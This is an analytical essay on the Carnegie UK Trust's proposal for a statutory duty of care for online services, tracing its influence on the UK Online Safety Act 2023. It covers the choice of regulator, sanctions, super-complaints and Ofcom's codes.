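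Better figures would not always mean less harm. In the example, the rate of sexual comments fell by 60%, but if the service had meanwhile grown from 50 million comments a month to 100 million, the number of sexual comments would have fallen by only 20%, from 1.5 million to 1.2 million. The company could also improve its figures by deleting borderline posts, and the cycle would not count lawful posts removed by mistake. Offenders might move to another service, so Woods and Perrin wanted the regulator to watch for problems that moved. Because companies would take the measurements themselves, the regulator would need to use its proposed powers to demand information and inspect services.

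Counting artefacts also fails to show how badly they affect people. One message may do a child more damage than a hundred insults. The template was supposed to cover impact, but it is not clear how it could without measuring effects on at least a sample of individuals. Surveys are the most promising way to do this. In September 2018 Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office published a survey in which 13% of adult internet users said they had experienced scams, fraud or identity theft, and Woods and Perrin saw this work as a possible early step towards the cycle. If artefacts became rarer but just as many teenagers reported abuse, the regulator would have good reason to doubt the template.

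Encryption makes measurement harder still, because a company that cannot read messages cannot sample them. Woods and Perrin treated encryption as a business decision, and wanted companies that encrypted messages to provide a stronger complaints service in return. This would help someone who received abuse in a large encrypted group, but it would do little about a group whose members had joined to exchange images of child abuse, since none of them would complain. Woods and Perrin had cited reports of such trading on messaging apps. A footnote to the January revision quotes WhatsApp as saying that it scanned profile photos and group information, which were not encrypted. This scanning might reveal a group that advertised itself, but it would not show how much abuse took place inside.

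### Why Ofcom

Some statutory duties of care have no regulator. Under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, for example, an injured visitor sues the occupier. Perrin and Woods thought relying on users to sue would not work for social media because a user has so much less power than the company. They also rejected self-regulation because the industry's interests differed from the public's.

They wanted an existing regulator because a new one would take too long. The government first proposed Ofcom in December 2000, Parliament passed an Act to create it in 2002, and it began work on 29 December 2003, at a cost of £120m in 2018 prices. An existing body could start sooner and would already have staff and expertise. The shortlist of May 2018 had four candidates, and the April 2019 report added the Information Commissioner's Office. The authors passed over four of the five:

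- **British Board of Film Classification (BBFC):** it had its hands full with age verification for pornography sites, and had missed the launch date. The 2019 report added a doubt about how independent people would consider it.
- **Advertising Standards Authority (ASA):** it concentrated on advertising, and so large a new task could damage that work.
- **Information Commissioner's Office (ICO):** it was taking on new data protection powers and more than doubling in size, so the authors thought it could not manage another expansion.
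- **Health and Safety Executive (HSE):** it had over 800 scientists and analysts and a strong record of regulating by risk, but no specialism in online industries.

Ofcom had regulated harm in broadcasting for over 15 years, had a strong research department, and was used to dealing with multinational companies. It had about 790 staff and an annual income of £110m to £120m. The Commons Science and Technology Committee also recommended Ofcom for the role and wanted it to take on the responsibility by October 2019.

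These are sensible reasons, though Perrin had helped create Ofcom and so was not wholly detached. The main weakness is the cost estimate. In May 2018, when the duty would have covered only large services, Perrin and Woods put the cost in the "low tens of millions of pounds". Their evidence to the Lords named ten services that would probably qualify. By April 2019 the duty covered far more services, yet the estimate had not changed. In January they had accepted that new responsibilities would require more resources, but said the regulator would still deal with far fewer companies than the ICO or the HSE. Even £30m would have been about a quarter of Ofcom's existing income, so the claim that the work would not unbalance the organisation looks optimistic.

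The Carnegie UK proposal first suggested funding the regulator from a planned tax on internet companies' revenues. In 2019 it also offered the more usual option of charging the regulated companies, with the larger ones paying most of the total. It described both as "polluter pays", but that is only loosely true, because a company with high revenue and little harmful content would pay more than a small company with a lot of it.

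### Sanctions

Ofcom would try to improve a company's conduct before punishing it, as the HSE does. It could accept a binding promise to make changes, or issue a notice ordering the company to stop doing something. A publicity order would make the company display a message about its offence on its most-viewed screen. Another suggestion was restorative justice, in which victims would tell directors their stories face to face.

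The largest fines would match those in data protection law, at €20m or 4% of annual global turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage would set the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500m, so a company with a turnover of €50bn could be fined up to €2bn. Woods and Perrin expected the regulator to be lenient with start-ups that cooperated.

Woods and Perrin were not sure that fines would be enough, since the largest companies held tens of billions of dollars in cash and could insure against many types of fine. They cited research on British financial companies finding that reputational damage cost a company nine times as much as the fine. This effect may be weaker for social networks, because people can change their bank more easily than they can leave a network that all their friends use. In January 2019 their preliminary view was that directors should also be personally liable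 to fines, although they could not see how this would work against a director of a company established abroad. Another possibility was a corporate offence modelled on a 2017 law against helping others to evade tax, under which a company's only defence is that it had adequate procedures to prevent the crime.

Perrin and Woods were most cautious about imprisoning directors and blocking services. They imagined a riot in which people died after a company had ignored the regulator's warnings about the design features that helped to spread it. A director who feared prison might suppress lawful speech across a whole platform, and blocking or suspending a platform would silence innocent users. However, courts imposed immediate prison sentences in 7% of health and safety convictions, so it might seem odd to exempt social media. In 2018 Perrin and Woods left both questions for further debate. In 2019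 they expressed strong reservations about arresting directors and wrote that blocking a large general platform would need "really compelling grounds", but they did not rule out either measure.

### From lawsuits to super-complaints

In May 2018 Perrin and Woods proposed a right to sue over systemic failings, but not over a single harmful post. They dropped this right in the January 2019 revision and gave fuller reasons in the April report. The duty was meant to prevent harm across a whole system, which they thought a regulator could judge better than a court deciding one person's case. Claimants might add allegations of systemic failure to ordinary disputes about content, so that a company faced the same complaint twice. Very few people could afford to sue without legal aid. Perrin and Woods also mentioned worries about a "compensation culture" and about lawyers who chased business after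 data breaches.

The last two reasons are hard to reconcile, because a right that very few people can afford to use is unlikely to produce a flood of claims. Lawyers who worked for a share of the damages might make both true, but they would probably choose the claims that paid best rather than those that exposed the worst design. The argument about the regulator's role is stronger. If judges and Ofcom both decided what reasonable care required, a company could follow Ofcom's code and still lose in court.

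SCL's *Tackling misinformation and disinformation online*, a comment on the government's later White Paper, predicted that individuals would still try to bring "bad claims" based on the duty even if they had no right to sue under it. A statute would therefore need to exclude such claims expressly, which Carnegie's draft wording did not yet do. People would keep their existing rights, such as the right to sue for defamation.

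Instead of individual claims, Woods and Perrin suggested super-complaints, in which an approved organisation, such as a children's charity, complains to the regulator about a feature of a service that causes harm. A charity can gather evidence from hundreds of families and show a pattern that no single family could see. Woods and Perrin intended this as a safeguard against a regulator that was slow or overlooked a problem, but it is only a partial one because the complaint goes to the same regulator. If Ofcom still refused to act, the charity's remaining option would be judicial review, in which a court considers whether a public body has acted lawfully.

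A super-complaint also does not compensate anyone. The April report mentioned an alternative that could, in which organisations would bring collective claims on behalf of the people affected, based on Article 80 of the GDPR, but it did not choose between the two. In 2018 the authors had wanted an independent appeals panel and a body, perhaps an ombudsman, to improve the handling of individual complaints. By April 2019 the panel was no longer on their list, and they wrote that they had not had the capacity to consider an ombudsman fully. Individuals would not be able to complain to the regulator either, so a user whom a company's own complaints process had failed would have had no new way to get a decision on their case.

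## What the Online Safety Act kept and what it changed

The Online Safety Act 2023 kept several parts of the Carnegie UK proposal, including Ofcom as regulator, compulsory risk assessments, fines based on turnover and super-complaints. It replaced the proposal's general duty to prevent foreseeable harm with many separate duties, the strongest of which concern illegal content and content harmful to children.

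### From the proposal to the Act

Two parliamentary committees backed a duty of care in early 2019, but they wanted different things from it. In January the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, in *Impact of social media and screen-use on young people's health*, recommended a duty towards users under 18 and adults in particularly vulnerable groups. It also asked the government to consider a rule like Germany's, requiring companies to decide within 24 hours how to handle reports of potentially illegal content. Such a rule would regulate individual posts, an approach Woods and Perrin wanted to get away from.

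*Regulating in a Digital World*, the House of Lords Communications Committee's March 2019 report, came closer to Woods and Perrin's plan. It described their proposal at length, credited them, and recommended that Ofcom enforce a duty of care. However, the duty would cover content that was harmful but lawful, such as cyberbullying and the promotion of self-harm, while illegal content would stay under the existing rules until after Brexit. For adults, the Act eventually imposed duties on illegal content and dropped most of those proposed for lawful content.

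In its *Online Harms White Paper* of 8 April 2019, the UK Government promised a statutory duty of care under which companies would take reasonable steps to keep users safe. The duty would also cover other people harmed by activity on a service, and the White Paper gave the same kind of example as Woods and Perrin, a victim of image sharing who does not use the service. The government had not decided who the regulator would be. The Home Secretary would have the power to approve the codes of practice on terrorism and child sexual abuse.

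Woods, Perrin and Walsh welcomed the White Paper but doubted that the government had understood the duty. In Carnegie UK Trust's *Response to The Online Harms White Paper* (2019), they objected that the government had not asked companies for a thorough risk assessment. They also objected that it had organised its codes around eleven types of content, so a company would have to classify a post before it knew which code applied. They thought the sample codes put too much emphasis on taking posts down. After meeting officials, they accepted that the government had intended something more systemic.

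To demonstrate the alternative, Carnegie UK Trust published its own *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill* on 18 December 2019. It had 20 sections and about 60 clauses, roughly twice as many as Perrin and Woods had guessed in 2018. The bill stayed short because it amended the Communications Act 2003, which let Ofcom use powers it already had. It required eight codes. Six dealt with matters common to all harms, such as risk assessment, service design and complaints, and only two dealt with types of content (child sexual abuse and national security).

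In February 2020 the government said it would go ahead with a duty of care and make Ofcom the regulator, which Carnegie UK Trust (2020) welcomed. A draft Online Safety Bill followed in May 2021, and the Act became law on 26 October 2023.

### How much of this was Carnegie's doing

The Lords committee's report, which based its recommendation of a duty of care largely on Woods and Perrin's work, is the best evidence of their influence. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee also quoted their view that a voluntary code was no longer enough. The government acknowledged their work less directly. According to Parallel Parliament's *Regulating in a Digital World (Communications Committee Report)* (2019), a minister told the Lords in June 2019 that the government agreed with the committee that a duty of care was an effective response.

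Carnegie and Essex claim more influence for the work. In 2020 Carnegie UK Trust told MPs that both committees had endorsed its model and that the White Paper proposed a "variant" of it. The first claim is generous to Carnegie, because the Commons committee's duty mainly protected children, but the second is fair. Essex's claim has grown since April 2019, when the University of Essex's *Social media reforms receive conditional welcome from our internet law expert* (2019) reported that the White Paper included elements of the work. The university now states that the work "resulted in" the Act.

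Woods and Perrin proposed a statutory duty of care overseen by a regulator when the government had no settled policy, and ministers took up the idea within about a year. They had much less control over the legislation that followed, and by 2021 they were asking Parliament to put a general duty back into a bill that supposedly followed their model.

### The proposal and the Act compared

The table compares Carnegie's draft bill, which put the proposal into statutory language, with the Act.

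| | Carnegie's draft bill (2019) | Online Safety Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | One duty to prevent harm so far as reasonably practicable (s. 2) | Separate duties on illegal content and on content harmful to children (ss. 9–12 for user-to-user services, ss. 26–29 for search) |
| Length | 20 sections | 241 sections and 17 schedules |
| Services | Services that organise and display users' content (s. 3) | User-to-user and search services (ss. 3–4), and providers of pornography (Part 5) |
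| Lawful content harmful to adults | Covered | No duty to reduce harm; the largest services must offer filtering tools (s. 15) |
| Non-users | Protected from appreciable harm (s. 2) | Can report content and complain if it affects them (ss. 20–21); some protection from illegal content (ss. 9–10) |
| Risk assessment | All harms (s. 2) | Illegal content (s. 9) and harm to children (s. 11) |
| Effect of following a code | Ofcom takes it into account (ss. 5 and 12) | Company counts as complying (s. 49) |
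| Ministers and the codes | Ofcom consults them but need not follow their views (s. 5) | Can direct Ofcom to change a draft for certain exceptional reasons (s. 44) |
| Largest fine | £20m or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (s. 12) | £18m or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher (Schedule 13) |
| Individual right to sue for breach | None | None |
| Super-complaints | Yes, with a reply within 90 days (s. 8) | Yes (ss. 169–171) |

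The Online Safety Act is longer partly because the government wrote a largely free-standing law instead of amending the 2003 Act. But much of the extra length comes from dividing one duty into many, since each type of content and service needed its own definitions and exceptions.

The Act follows the proposal most closely on risk assessment. Section 9 requires an assessment to be "suitable and sufficient", a phrase also used in Carnegie's bill, which took it from health and safety regulations of 1999. A company must consider how the design of its service affects the risk, and must assess any significant change before making it. According to Carnegie's response, the White Paper contained no such requirement, so its later addition probably owes something to that criticism. The shared phrase is weaker evidence of Carnegie's influence, because government lawyers could have taken it directly from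 the 1999 regulations.

The Act covers more services than the proposal did. It includes search engines, which Woods and Perrin were undecided about, and one-to-one messages on services such as WhatsApp, which they had left out. Schedule 1 exempts email, text messages and ordinary voice calls. The White Paper had left out harms to consumers, but the government later accepted Carnegie's position on fraud, after Carnegie and other groups had campaigned for years to include scams. The Act treats fraud as a priority offence and requires the largest services to act against fraudulent advertisements (ss. 38–40). It did not adopt Carnegie's broad category of harm to democracy, although it covers some related crimes, such as foreign interference.

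The Act protects non-users less than Woods and Perrin proposed in 2019. The woman in their example, whose intimate images appear on a service she does not use, is fairly well covered, because the images are illegal and she can report them. If someone posts cruel but lawful lies about her, she can complain only if the service bans such posts or the content falls within another duty, and the company has no general obligation to reduce the harm to her.

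Ofcom can impose larger fines under the Act than Woods and Perrin proposed. A company with revenue of £10bn would face a maximum fine of £1bn, compared with £400m under Carnegie's bill. But Carnegie's bill would have let Ofcom itself order internet providers to block a service that had failed in its duty and risked serious harm, whereas under the Act Ofcom must apply to a court (s. 146). This extra check gives innocent users some protection.

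Ministers kept more control than Carnegie wanted. In 2019 Carnegie argued that the Home Secretary should not draft or approve rules about speech, however extreme the speech. Section 44 of the Act lets a minister direct Ofcom to change what it asks of companies, which Carnegie's bill would have prevented. The power is narrower than those in the 2021 draft because a minister can use it only for exceptional reasons connected with national security, public safety, public health or foreign relations.

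Neither the Carnegie proposal nor the Online Safety Act lets a person sue a company for breaching the duty. The White Paper had suggested that people could use the regulator's findings as evidence in claims for negligence or breach of contract. Those findings could help someone prove what a company did wrong, but not the other parts of a negligence claim.

### Why the duties on lawful content went

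Clause 11 of the 2021 draft bill contained a duty about lawful content harmful to adults. Carnegie UK Trust's *Tackling Online Abuse* (2021) called the clause "weak". The duty applied only to the largest platforms, and it required them to state in their terms of service how they would deal with such content and to apply those terms consistently. A platform could apparently have complied by stating that it would leave racist abuse up and then consistently doing so.

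The clause on lawful but harmful content became the most disputed part of the bill. Critics argued that if ministers listed kinds of lawful speech as harmful, companies would remove that speech to avoid penalties. By 2021 the Lords committee that had recommended a duty of care for lawful content in 2019 was arguing that the law should cover only criminal content. During the Conservative leadership contest of 2022, Kemi Badenoch objected that Parliament should not legislate for hurt feelings. The government dropped the duty that November.

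Ministers replaced it with what they called a "triple shield" for adults. Companies must deal with illegal content, and the largest services must also enforce their own terms and give adults tools to filter out certain material, such as content that encourages self-harm or abuses people because of their race. Section 71 also limits the largest services' ability to remove content or ban users when their terms don't allow it.

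Fear of excessive deletion was reasonable, but it was odd to object to clause 11 on that ground, because the clause did not require anyone to delete anything. The argument depended on how nervous companies would react to an official list. A general duty without such a list might have worried them less, since they could have met much of it without removing posts. But it would also have left them less certain which lawful speech they had to act on, which was Graham Smith's objection to the proposal.

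Carnegie UK Trust had criticised the idea behind the second part of the shield before ministers adopted it. In its 2020 evidence, it argued that relying on companies to enforce their own terms would leave the firms that had failed to reduce harm responsible for reducing it. A company can remove a term that it finds hard to enforce. Carnegie also thought the line between illegal and lawful content was a poor basis for regulation, because it encouraged companies to wait until something bad had happened and then decide whether it was a crime.

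### How Ofcom's codes work

Ofcom's codes recommend specific measures for meeting the Act's duties. A company assesses its risks, then finds the measures that apply to a service of its size, type and level of risk. For example, the codes on protecting children recommend that certain services keep harmful content out of children's feeds if they use recommendation systems and pose a risk to children. A company may choose a different method, but must be able to explain how it meets the duty.

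Section 49 gives companies a strong reason to follow the codes. The law treats a company that takes all the measures a code recommends for a safety duty as complying with that duty. Lawyers call this a safe harbour. It does not cover the separate duty to assess risk, so a company that follows the code must still carry out the assessment.

The two rules do not fit together well. Suppose a video service's assessment finds that adults are using a new virtual gift tool to win children's trust, and no measure in the code deals with gifts. The company must record the risk. But if it has taken every measure the code recommends, the law treats it as having met its duty to protect children from that risk, even if it leaves the tool unchanged. Carnegie's bill would have required it to take any reasonably practicable precaution, and stated expressly that circumstances might call for measures beyond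 a code. The safe harbour also departed from the government's first plan, because the White Paper had stated that the overarching duty applied even where no code existed.

Carnegie's programme ended in October 2023, but Carnegie UK's *Online Harms And A Statutory Duty Of Care (archive)* records that Woods and Walsh continued to work on the Act's implementation. They worked through the Online Safety Act Network, which brings together charities and other campaigners. The network argued that Ofcom had turned a duty to reduce risk into a checklist, and that the safe harbour let companies ignore dangers they had found themselves. It wanted companies to be required to act on any risks they identified in their assessments. This developed Carnegie's 2019 complaint that detailed codes would replace a company's own assessment of its service.

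Ofcom replied that the Act limited what it could put in a code. Schedule 4 requires each measure to be proportionate, technically feasible and detailed enough for companies to understand what it involves. An instruction to reduce every risk by any suitable means would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for detail. Ofcom also wanted evidence that a measure worked before recommending it, and described the first codes as a foundation. In June 2025 it proposed further measures, including protections for children who livestream.

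Ofcom's reply defends Ofcom well but does not answer the criticism of the Act. The legal protection comes from section 49, which Parliament could amend to make following a code strong rather than conclusive evidence of compliance. That would give companies less certainty. The existing rule answers part of Smith's complaint about vagueness, because a small forum can find out what it has to do without guessing what a regulator will later think reasonable. A compromise would keep full protection for the risks a code addresses and require reasonable steps against any other serious risk the company has identified.

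The case for such a change rests largely on how quickly services develop. Carnegie pointed out in 2020 that neither its own work nor the White Paper had mentioned disinformation about a pandemic, but that a general duty would have covered it when Covid-19 arrived. The notes to its draft bill also cite a minister's confirmation that section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, which requires suppliers to ensure that articles for use at work are safe, applies to AI and machine learning software. The section's drafters could not have had such software in mind in 1974. This example concerns workplaces, so it does not settle how the law should treat a chatbot used at home.

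### The Act in operation

The duties on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025, and the duties to protect children followed on 25 July. The filtering tools for adults were not yet compulsory then, because Ofcom had not published the register of the largest services that would have to provide them.

Ofcom's early fines were small compared with the legal maximum. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information, with a further daily penalty if it did not comply. In December it fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1m for inadequate age checks. Both cases involved fairly clear failures, and neither required Ofcom to decide whether a large platform had designed its recommendation system with enough care, the kind of judgement Woods and Perrin wanted a regulator to make.

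Parliament has also amended the Act through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows ministers to make rules giving independent researchers access to companies' information. This could help with a weakness in the harm reduction cycle, in which companies would have measured their own performance. Ministers have also used their power to add to the list of priority offences, which now includes cyberflashing (sending someone an unwanted sexual image). Companies already had some duties about such images because sending them was a crime, but the stricter duties did not apply until ministers changed the list.
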